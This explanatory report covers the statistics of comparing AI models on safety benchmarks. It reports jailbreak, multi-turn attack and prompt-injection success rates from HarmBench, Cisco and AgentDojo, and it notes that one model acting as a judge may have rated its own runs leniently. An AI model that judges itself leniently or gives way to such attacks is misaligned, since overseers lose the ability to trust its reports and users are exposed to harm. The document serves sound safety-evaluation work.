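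ρ was about 0.74 for these maths problems. For a typical system on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.03. Both sets of tasks test ability, and the correlation between safety prompts could be closer to either value. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in XSTest and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, as having a highly repetitive structure, which suggests that clustering deserves attention in safety tests too.

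A benchmark can contain many prompts but few distinct requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. For each request and language, it used three templates and filled each in five ways, producing up to 15 harmful versions. One language can therefore have up to 3,000 harmful prompts. These would be about as informative as 264 independent prompts with the correlation from the maths problems, or around 2,000 with the much weaker correlation from the coding tasks.

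Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which use the test results to estimate how similar the scores are within each group of related questions. In one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. But this correction needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave accurate intervals.

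Qiu found the same weakness in a related method, which resamples whole groups. That method's intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the coding tasks came from one software project. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results that cover more groups and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which worked well for average scores. A safety benchmark's makers could do the same if they published which template each prompt came from.

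### Many comparisons at once

A reader who compares many scores will find some differences that look convincing by chance. Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair in seven categories makes 105 comparisons. At the 5% level, about five of these would appear significant even if all six models were equally safe in every category. On the same assumption, DeepSight's 14 models and nine tests would produce about 41 false positives in 819 comparisons, and Contreras's 20 models and ten domains would produce about 95 in 1,900.

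The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 105 comparisons, a gap must be about 3.5 times its standard error to be significant, instead of 1.96 times. Detecting the gap between 8% and 20% with 80% power then takes about 305 prompts per model instead of 128. In a category of 25 prompts, the smallest gap that would be significant under McNemar's test is 52 points, with one model failing 13 prompts that the other passes and passing every prompt that the other fails.

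This correction gives very different results for three of the published gaps already described. The calculations below treat the models as if they had answered separate prompts. They also assume that Li and colleagues' self-harm category has 317 prompts, the average for their 11 broad categories.

| Comparison | Prompts | Gap | 95% interval | Gap in standard errors | Needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
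| Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-4o on manipulation (DeepSight) | about 90 | 32 points | 22 to 42 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 on self-harm (Li and colleagues) | 317 (assumed) | 7 points | 1 to 13 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Grok 3 and Nova Lite on privacy and impersonation (Contreras) | 22 | 18 points | −9 to 45 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The manipulation gap remains clearly significant after the correction for multiple comparisons, although overlapping test scenarios could make it less certain than it looks. The self-harm gap would be significant on its own, but it is one of 33 comparisons among three models in 11 categories, enough to expect more than one false positive. The privacy gap is weak evidence of a difference even before the correction.

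Bonferroni's correction is strict and will hide some real differences. A buyer who notices the self-harm gap while looking through the whole table needs the correction, but a charity that decided before seeing any results to compare two particular models on self-harm doesn't, because it makes only one comparison.

### Testing a whole table for interaction

An analyst can test whether a whole table contains more interaction than chance would produce, instead of testing pairs of models one at a time. Bhatti and Vaddina did this for results from HarmBench and from SORRY-Bench, a 2024 test of refusals with 44 categories of ten prompts each. They started with a statistical model in which the log-odds of a harmful response depend only on how safe the language model is and how difficult the column is. They then used it to generate artificial tables with the same number of trials in each cell as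 the real data, so any interaction in those tables must be noise.

| Data | Rows and columns | Interaction's share of variation, observed | Share produced by chance (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19 models, 16 attacks | 18.5% | 5.8% to 7.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 models, 44 categories | 20.3% | 16.2% to 17.6% |

The two observed shares are nearly equal but have very different explanations. Most of the interaction in HarmBench is real rather than sampling noise. But its columns are attack methods, so the result shows that different attacks work on different models. It doesn't show whether the models are also weak in different categories of harm. The models are also old.

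SORRY-Bench's columns are categories, so it is the closer match to a category profile. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that noise accounts for 84% of its interaction share. The observed share is still above the range that chance produced, so the models seem to have somewhat different weak categories. But with ten prompts per category, most of the apparent pattern would change with new prompts.

Bhatti and Vaddina also tested a popular argument for combining models, that their ranking changes from one attack to another. In the HarmBench results, 43.8% of model pairs changed order on at least one of 16 attacks. When they simulated models that were all equally vulnerable to each attack, so that any difference was due to chance, 99.2% of pairs changed order at least once.

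Chance produces so many changes because equally safe models have no true order. Under each attack, one of them comes out ahead by chance, and the same model will almost never come out ahead under all 16. Real models often differ in overall safety, which keeps their order more stable. The number of pairs that change order is therefore no evidence of complementary strengths.

The same reasoning applies to DeepSight, where in 89 of 91 pairs each model was safer than the other on at least one test. If the order on each of the nine tests were random, about 90.6 pairs would show this pattern on average, so the count is not evidence that models have different strengths. The evidence for that in DeepSight is the size of particular gaps, such as the one on manipulation.

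### Adjusting a category score for noise

A buyer doesn't have to choose between believing a category score completely and ignoring it. Suppose that a model's overall score and the category's difficulty predict a failure rate of 15%, but the model's observed rate is 10 points higher. Some of those 10 points are probably noise. The best estimate lies between the prediction and the observed score, and statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It keeps the following share of the deviation:

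weight = t² / (t² + s²)

Here t is how far models' true category rates typically differ from their predicted rates, and s is the standard error of the category score. With 50 prompts in the category, s is about 5 points. If t is 4 points, the weight is 0.39. The 10-point deviation then shrinks to about 4 points, so the estimated failure rate is 19% instead of 25%.

With the same assumptions, the adjustment would reduce the deviation to 2.4 points for 25 prompts, 5.6 for 100 and 8.3 for 400. Even after the adjustment, the 95% range for the true deviation with 50 prompts runs from about −2 to +10 points.

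An analyst can estimate t by measuring how much the category deviations vary across many models and subtracting the variance due to noise. Bhatti and Vaddina's results allow a rough version of this estimate. If 84% of the interaction in SORRY-Bench is noise, the average weight is about 0.16, and a typical 10-point deviation shrinks to 1.6 points. For the attacks in HarmBench, about 65% of the interaction is real, so the same deviation shrinks to 6.5 points.

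The standard error in this formula should come from the predicted rate. If a model has no failures in 25 prompts, using its observed rate gives a standard error of zero and a weight of 1. The perfect score then receives no adjustment, although perfect scores on few prompts are among those that need it most. Shrinkage also helps correct for the luck that tends to inflate the best of several scores.

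Shrinkage can understate a real but unusual weakness by treating it as probably noise. If most models differ only slightly from their predicted scores, t will be small, and a model with a serious gap in its safety training will look better than it should. Testing more prompts in that category would show whether the weakness is real, because the weight on the model's measured score approaches 1 as the standard error falls.

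### When a category score is worth reporting

Designers of school and professional examinations have long faced a similar problem. Candidates want separate scores for algebra and geometry, but each part may have too few questions for its score to be reliable. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for whether such a subscore is worth reporting. Under this test, the algebra score adds value only if it estimates a candidate's true algebra ability more accurately than the total score does.

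For a safety benchmark, the candidates are models and the subscores are category failure rates. The accuracy of a category score is the share of its variance across models that reflects true differences, known as its reliability:

accuracy of the category score = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The overall score's accuracy for a category is the square of its correlation with the models' true rates in that category. The overall score is based on many more prompts, but it doesn't reflect strengths or weaknesses specific to the category.

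The table below is for an invented benchmark with seven equal categories, an average failure rate of 15% and category deviations with a true spread of 4 points. Each percentage in the table is the share of the true differences between models in one category that a score can account for.

| True spread of models' overall failure rates | 25 prompts per category: category score | 25 prompts: overall score | 50 prompts per category: category score | 50 prompts: overall score |
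|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (nearly tied) | 28% | 7% | 44% | 10% |
| 6 points | 50% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| 12 points (far apart) | 76% | 86% | 86% | 88% |

When the models are nearly tied overall, the category score is a better guide to a category than the overall score, even with only 25 prompts, although it is still a poor one. The overall score is the better guide to every category when the models are far apart, even with 50 prompts. In the middle row, the category score becomes more useful at about 40 prompts. HarmBench has fewer prompts than that for harassment and more for each of its other named harms, such as cybercrime, but the threshold would change if the spreads were different.

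Haberman also considered an estimate that combines the subscore and the total, which is at least as accurate as either alone when the variances are known. The shrinkage formula is a simple version of that idea. Both methods need results from enough models to estimate how much true category rates vary. Three models are too few, so a buyer comparing only three would have to take that estimate from a larger set of models tested on the same benchmark.

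## How the judge, the attack and added defences change a profile

More prompts make a failure rate more precise, but they don't correct a judge that mislabels certain responses, a test that leaves out the attacks users will try, or a mismatch between the model tested and the product deployed. Giving every model the same test cancels out these errors when models are compared only if the errors affect all the models equally, and several experiments have found that they don't.

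### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Zhang measured how much the wording of a judge's instructions matters, using one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text prompts. The judge was always Claude Sonnet 4.6, used with 12 versions of the instructions. In six versions, the judge had to split a response into separate claims and assess each one, and in the other six it had to give a single overall assessment. Half of each group gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert, and the other half only described the task. Each of these four combinations came in three phrasings. All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

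The judge produced about 28,800 verdicts, and Zhang excluded the 4.6% that a program could not read.

| Model | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | Swing across all 12 versions | Largest swing from phrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
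| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek V3's failure rate nearly tripled, from 13.3% to 37.5%, when the judge's instructions changed but the model's responses did not. Most of the change came from phrasing. The rate was 20.3% when the instruction was "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it was "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Both versions asked for an overall assessment and gave the judge no expert role, so an evaluator could easily have picked either without expecting the choice to matter.

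The order of the models was more stable than their failure rates. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.89, so two versions typically disagreed about fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 had the highest failure rate under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The models in the middle changed places. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safer than GLM-5 under some versions and less safe under others.

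Zhang also repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the prompts, to see which changes of order might depend on the choice of prompts. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two versions in 83.6% of the resamples, and MiniMax and GPT-4.1 changed order in 51.5%. MiniMax's first place was therefore less certain than Zhang's summary suggests, but DeepSeek's last place was secure.

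The gap between two models can change a lot even when the overall ranking is stable. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 both failed on 3.9% of prompts under one version, but under another Kimi failed on 17.7% and GPT-4.1 on 5.2%. A buyer deciding whether GPT-4.1 was worth a higher price would have reached different conclusions from the two results.

The categories differed even more than the models did. The rates below are averages over the six models.

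| HarmBench category | Prompts | Average failure rate | Swing across all 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

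Copyright accounts for most of the instability. It makes up a quarter of the prompts, so its 39.6-point swing contributes 9.9 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average overall failure rate moved. The definition of harm doesn't settle whether a paraphrase or a short excerpt of a protected text counts as harmful. HarmBench's scoring avoids this by comparing the response with the protected text. A bank or a charity could leave copyright out of its comparison.

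The small swings in the other categories are swings in an average across six models, so they can hide larger changes in individual models. The 3.1 points for illegal activity could come from one model moving by 18.6 points while the other five stayed still. For harassment, the judge found no harmful response under any version, so the swing of zero doesn't show how consistently it would label responses that were closer to harmful.

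The main limitation of Zhang's experiment is that no humans labelled the responses, so it doesn't show which version is right. The judge was also one of the six models tested. An appendix that recalculates the swings lists GLM-5's as 6.4 points instead of 18.6, although the other five models' figures agree to within a point. Several of the models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, already have successors.

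In a second experiment by Zhang with three judges, GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5 may not be stricter, because it judged only responses to the third phrasing of each combination, which had produced the highest rates in the first experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had labelled about 17% of responses to those phrasings harmful.

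### When a judge's errors cancel out

A judge can make two kinds of error: it can miss harmful responses, and it can raise false alarms about safe ones. Suppose that it labels a share h of the harmful responses as harmful (its hit rate) and also a share f of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use these two rates to relate a published failure rate to the true one, p:

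published rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

If h and f are the same for two models, the published gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by (h − f). The published gap is smaller than the true one, but as long as the judge does better than chance, the models are in the right order and the judge's errors don't affect the choice between them.

The invented models A and B actually fail on 12% and 5% of self-harm prompts. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones would report failure rates of 13.4% for A and 7.4% for B, so B would still be the better choice. But if the judge wrongly flagged 12% of B's safe responses, perhaps because B discusses self-harm at length before declining to help, B's reported rate would be 15.9% and A would look safer. The reported rates would be equal if the judge wrongly flagged 9.4% of B's safe responses. False alarms matter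 more than misses here because most of the responses are safe.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models but make different errors on each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail on half of the prompts, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the published failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful responses from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless responses from the second. Knowing that a judge agrees with people 80% or 93% of the time is therefore not enough to show that its errors affect two models' scores equally.

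The best evidence that judge errors cancel out comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety in different countries. It simulated judge errors 1,000 times by randomly flipping labels at rates based on observed disagreements. The models' rankings barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. But random flips affect all models in much the same way, and the paper says that the simulations don't rule out systematic bias.

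Other studies have found such bias. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, on 5.3 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's judge was stricter about what counted as a successful attack, so its failure rates were lower. The disagreement between the judges varied by up to 24 points across models and 25 across attacks, so the choice of judge affected comparisons. The test left out HarmBench's copyright prompts, so the problem is not confined to copyright.

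An automated judge put o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, but compared with human labels, it had underestimated Claude's share of safe responses by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5. This difference in error accounted for more than three quarters of the published gap between the two models.

Changing the judge can also change which model ranks first. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the two judges whose verdicts HELM Safety publishes for 44 models, most of them now old. The verdicts matched on 82.8% of the HarmBench responses, and the resulting rankings put about 7% of model pairs in opposite orders. The rankings had different models in first place and shared only three of their top five. On XSTest's harmless requests, which measure over-refusal, the two top fives shared one model. The selection cost also depended on the judge.

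In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four common judges with 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the category of harm. But people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore compatible with the 93% agreement reported for HarmBench's judge on its validation set. It applies to the doubtful cases, which decide a comparison between two fairly safe models.

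According to the audit's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these flagged responses, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) The 22% figure should not be used to correct ordinary benchmark scores, because some of the attacks made thousands of attempts at each prompt, which gave the judge thousands of chances to wrongly flag a response as harmful.

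A judge may also favour its own responses. In one set of agent tests that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, one of the five models tested also served as the judge. It recorded successful attacks in 26.3% of its own runs and 57.5% of the other four models' runs. It may have been the safest model, or it may have judged itself leniently, and the data are consistent with both.

When a judge's errors differ between categories, they affect some decisions more than others. If a judge is too strict about fraud for every model, the models' order for fraud is still correct, and a buyer can use it. But fraud will have too much influence on the overall scores, and a developer who compares one model's fraud and self-harm rates may try to fix the wrong problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the amount of disagreement among six judges depended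 on which aspect of safety they were assessing, which makes comparisons between categories especially doubtful.

Poorly chosen prompts can also make a category's score misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the "Political Activities" category of an older benchmark, where attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had succeeded more than 80% of the time. They judged that only one of its ten prompts clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model could therefore get a bad score in this category by answering reasonable questions.

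A deployer could try to solve these problems by writing its own definition of harm into the judge's instructions. A charity, for instance, may want its service to discuss self-harm frankly, which a stricter judge would count as a failure. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety departed from the one they had learned in training. Yet Zhang's result suggests that even accidental changes in wording may shift a judge's verdicts.

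Checking a sample of verdicts by hand is more reliable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. The person's labels agreed closely with the judge's (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and agreement was similar in all three forms, so the judge probably did not cause the differences between them. However, only one person did the labelling.

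A sample used to choose between two models should include enough responses from each to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That many would reveal a large bias but could easily miss a smaller one. With 100 safe responses from each of A and B, a tester would detect the difference between false-alarm rates of 3% and 9.4% only about half the time, even though that difference is enough to erase B's advantage on self-harm.

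### Single messages and whole conversations

Most benchmarks score a model's response to a single message, but people who want harmful help can keep trying. In May 2026, Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models, each with 2,006 single messages and about 466 attacks within conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows seven of the results. The single-message rates for Amazon's Nova models are derived from the differences that Cisco published.

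| Model | Failure rate, single messages | Failure rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

All the models took the same two tests, but moving from single messages to conversations affected them differently. GPT-5.4 was far safer than Nova 2 Lite against single messages but far less safe in conversations, where the gap was 16.8 points. The 466 attacks per model came from only about 97 conversations, so this gap is less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Even counting each conversation as a single observation, it is more than three times its standard error. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 in conversations is only 3.3 points and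 could be due to chance.

On these results, a buyer would prefer GPT-5.4 to Nova 2 Lite for a product that accepts one message at a time, but Nova 2 Lite for one that offers long conversations. The failure rates don't measure over-refusal, which could change either decision.

Cisco also concludes that the two tests reveal different failures. Single messages succeeded most often for hate speech (27.5%), profanity (26.5%) and specialized advice (23.2%), while conversations succeeded most often for murder (61.3%). The evidence here is weaker because the prompts are categorized differently in the two tests. In the conversation test, the main categories have 75 attacks each, or five per model, so one successful attack changes a model's category rate by 20 points. Cisco advises against using these figures to compare models. Its report therefore supports the claim that the models' overall order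 changes, but it can't provide a category profile for conversations.

The failure rates also don't estimate how often ordinary users would get harmful answers. Cisco deliberately included prompts that had a high success rate, and tested the models without the filters and instructions a finished product would add. It took the success labels from an existing dataset and doesn't report how accurate they are. If the labels were less accurate for long conversations, some of the difference between the two tests comes from labelling errors.

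Failure rates also depend on how many attempts the tester makes per prompt. Suppose one model always fails on the same 10% of prompts, and another has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, both have a failure rate of 10%. If the tester makes ten attempts and counts a prompt as failed when any of them succeeds, the first model's rate stays at 10% while the second's rises to about 65%. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore differ greatly against a persistent attacker.

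Published comparisons don't always keep the number of attempts equal. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which one attack on an older Llama model had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second from a single response.

### The model and its defences

Companies rarely deploy a model on its own. They add instructions, filters and limits on what it can do, and these can matter as much as the choice of model. Bhatti and Vaddina compared results for GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo's tests of agents. The failure rate was 47.7% without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest defence tested. These rates match 300 and 43 failures in the 629 tests of AgentDojo's first release, so chance can't explain the difference.

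Every defence in AgentDojo's public results lowered the failure rate when defended and undefended agents faced the same family of attacks. This is the fair comparison because the results include 15 attack families for undefended agents but only one for defended agents, and that one is unusually effective. Comparing defended runs with the undefended average over all 15 made one defence appear to raise the failure rate, to 41.7%.

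Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that defences change failure rates more than the choice of model does. Their data make that doubtful as a general rule, because the safest configuration, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed only once in 478 tests with the same family of attacks. The results do justify their practical recommendation that a pool should consist of models paired with defences. An undefended GPT-4o and a defended one are different options, with different failure rates and possibly different abilities to complete the user's task.

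Adding the same defence to every model can change their safety ranking. Suppose A fails on 12% of self-harm prompts and B on 5%. A filter that stops three quarters of the harmful responses from each would reduce these rates to 3% and 1.3%, so B would still be safer. But if A's harmful responses are blunt and B's are subtle, the filter might stop 90% of A's and 70% of B's. A would then fail on 1.2% of prompts and B on 1.5%. A filter that covers only some categories would also change both profiles unevenly, for example by removing most failures on weapons and none on fraud.

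Even ordinary settings can have large effects. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast, so that it works through a problem before answering, cut the failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, with 100 HarmBench prompts. The attacks succeeded 77% of the time when the model had its recommended system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 47% of the time when it had none. Smaller technical differences, such as storing the model's parameters less precisely, moved the rate between 71% and 85%. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same prompts and publish quite different profiles because their settings differed.

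### Successive versions of a model

A profile also describes only one version of a model. The next version may have different weak points, as happened with Grok on biological threats in FAR.AI's tests. One pair of releases is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Cisco's results cover more pairs of older and newer models but include only overall failure rates. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate for single messages fell from 4.7% to 2.7%, while the rate in conversations changed little, from 23.5% to 24.7%. Nova 2 Lite had lower failure rates than Nova Lite in both tests. Claude Opus 4.6 failed more often in conversations than Claude Opus 4.5 (16.2% against 11.2%), but there were so few conversations that the increase could be due to chance. A newer version is therefore not always safer, and an improvement in one kind of test may not carry over to another.

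A model's name may not identify its version. Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their audit partly because companies often update them without notice. A buyer who relies on a profile needs to know the exact version, its settings and the date of the test, and should repeat the test after an update.

Cisco proposes holding back a new release if its failure rate rises by more than 3 points in any of the most vulnerable content types or attack methods. It chose 3 points because the margin of error for a model's overall single-message rate was at most 2.1 points. But the margin for the difference between two releases is larger, about 3 points even with all 2,006 prompts. For a content type with 200 prompts and a failure rate near 25%, the margin for that difference is about 8.5 points. A 3-point rule applied to single categories would therefore hold back many releases that were no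 less safe than the versions they were meant to replace.

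## Choosing one model from a profile and what the choice costs

Despite these uncertainties, a buyer has to choose a model, often from a leaderboard run by a company that sells access to several. Microsoft runs one for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and added safety scores to it in June 2025. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, suggested using the leaderboard's new chart of quality against safety to find either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best-performing model whose failure rate stays below a chosen limit.

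The safety scores come from HarmBench. According to Microsoft's documentation, the company sends each request directly, without an attack, and turns off the filters that Foundry normally applies. Instead of using HarmBench's seven categories, it reports scores for three groups: copyright requests, requests that refer to an accompanying text, and all others. It gives no separate score for fraud or self-harm.

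Two other leaderboards rank models on recognising hate speech and on knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. Both measure what a model can do, not how often it behaves harmfully.

Liu acknowledges that HarmBench covers a limited set of harmful topics, but says it can still provide "a high-level understanding of safety trends". Microsoft adds in its documentation that no single public benchmark can represent a system's safety in every scenario. It warns buyers that public benchmarks might not reflect performance on their own data, and recommends running an evaluation on that data.

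The documentation also advises buyers to start with a scenario-specific leaderboard if one matches their intended use. But most products receive several kinds of harmful request, so a buyer has to decide how much each category should count.

### Weighing failures by frequency and severity

The amount of harm to expect from a model depends on how often each kind of request arrives, how often the model fails on it and how bad each failure is:

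expected harm = sum over categories of (share of requests × severity × failure rate)

The share is the fraction of a product's harmful requests that fall into the category. Severity is a relative weight, so a failure in a category with severity 3 does three times as much harm as a failure in a category with severity 1.

A bank might expect 80% of the harmful requests it receives to concern fraud, 5% self-harm and 15% cybercrime. If all failures are equally severe, the invented models A and B from the first section compare as follows.

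| | Fraud | Self-harm | Cybercrime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 80% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| A's failure rate | 4% | 12% | 6% | |
| A's contribution to the total | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.7% |
| B's failure rate | 9% | 5% | 8% | |
| B's contribution to the total | 7.2 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 8.7% |

A is the better choice, because B's advantage on self-harm applies to only one harmful request in 20. B's extra failures on fraud and cybercrime add 4.3 points to its total, while A's extra failures on self-harm add 0.35 points. However, a bank might reasonably consider a self-harm failure much worse than a fraud failure. B becomes the better choice if a self-harm failure counts more than about 12 times (4.3 / 0.35) as much as a fraud or cybercrime failure.

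To use this result, the bank only needs to decide whether a self-harm failure is more or less than 12 times as bad. The next table shows that this threshold falls quickly if self-harm requests are more common and the ratio of fraud to cybercrime requests stays fixed.

| Severity of a self-harm failure | B is better if self-harm requests exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as the others) | 39% of harmful requests |
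| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 3% |

A bank that thinks the right severity is about 10 would therefore need a good estimate of what share of its requests involve self-harm, because 5% and 7% lead to different choices of model.

The failure rates are also uncertain. With 50 prompts per category, the 5-point gap on fraud has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. A's lead in the weighted total is 4.0 points, with a margin of about 8. If the three categories had equal weight, the margin for the total would be about 6 points. It is wider here because the total depends mostly on the 50 fraud prompts. A bank that can do more testing should use most of it on fraud.

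A large severity weight widens the margin of error further. If a self-harm failure counts 20 times as much as the others, B is ahead by 2.7 units, where one unit is the harm from one fraud failure per 100 harmful requests. The margin of error is then about 13 units, because the result depends heavily on 50 self-harm prompts.

With equal severities, A's lead means there is about an 84% probability that A is safer for this bank. That is enough to choose A if the models are otherwise equal, but not to justify paying much more for it.

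### Where the weights come from

Safety benchmarks rarely rate severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of these, 14 justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

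Estimates of how often each kind of request occurs are easier to find. Yu and colleagues took them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and combined them with results for 20 models from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. For each category, they multiplied the share of requests a model did not refuse by the category's share of user messages. Sexual content made up 5.9% of messages, violence and extremism 0.8%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%.

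This adjustment preserves the models' ranking within a single category, because it multiplies every model's rate by the same number. It can change the ranking when the four categories are added together, although Yu and colleagues say that the ranking is preserved. The table below is calculated from their figures for four of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | Requests not refused, average of four categories | Requests not refused per 1,000 user messages |
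|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 9.9% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.4% | 12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.9% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Llama 3 8B when the categories had equal weight, but lower when they were weighted by frequency. About 86% of the messages in these categories concerned sexual content, and Llama refused 80% of those requests while Opus refused 69%. Claude 3 Sonnet scored highest with both weightings, so a buyer choosing among all 20 models would not have needed the frequencies.

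This calculation treats every failure as equally severe, which few buyers would accept. Opus would rank above Llama again if a failure on sexual content counted less than about a fifteenth as much as a failure in the other three categories. Yu and colleagues also point out that WildChat's users are not a representative sample. A bank's customers probably send very different requests, so the bank would do better to sample the messages it receives.

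Severity can sometimes be expressed in money. Yu and colleagues estimated that a medium-sized platform's annual copyright liability is about $10,000. They started from a failure rate of about 0.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, under a set of known attacks. They estimated that about 1% of real interactions contain such attacks and that about two in every 1,000 copyright complaints lead to a lawsuit, then combined these figures with the platform's size and the damages awarded by courts. Any of these factors could be wrong by a large amount, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

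Such an estimate can help a buyer decide how much to spend on a safer model. It doesn't help the buyer decide which of two models is safer in one category, because only the failure rate differs between them, and a model that fails half as often has half the expected liability whatever the damages are.

### How priorities change the ranking

People within one company may weigh the same results differently. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested ability rather than safety, using 12 models and 406 tasks that involved finding security vulnerabilities in code. Half the tasks contained a known vulnerability, and the other half used the same code after it was repaired. *SecLens* then scored each model from 0 to 100 for each of five roles, giving different weights to measures such as missed vulnerabilities, false alarms, speed and cost.

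The table shows the scores of five models for two of the roles, when the models received the code directly in the prompt.

| Model | Chief information security officer | Head of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 73.3 (1st) | 66.2 (10th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 (2nd) | 73.3 (5th) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 51.1 (9th) | 76.9 (1st) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 (11th) | 76.7 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2 (12th) | 76.3 (3rd) |

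Qwen3-Coder's two scores are 31 points apart. It rarely reported a vulnerability, so it raised few false alarms but missed most real problems. The head of engineering's weights penalise false alarms, which waste developers' time, while the security officer's penalise missed vulnerabilities, especially critical ones.

Changes in a model's rank between roles matter more than differences between its scores, because some roles produce higher scores for every model. For example, all 12 models scored at least 77.9 in the autonomous-agent role. Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked first in three of the five roles, so different priorities do not always lead to a different choice.

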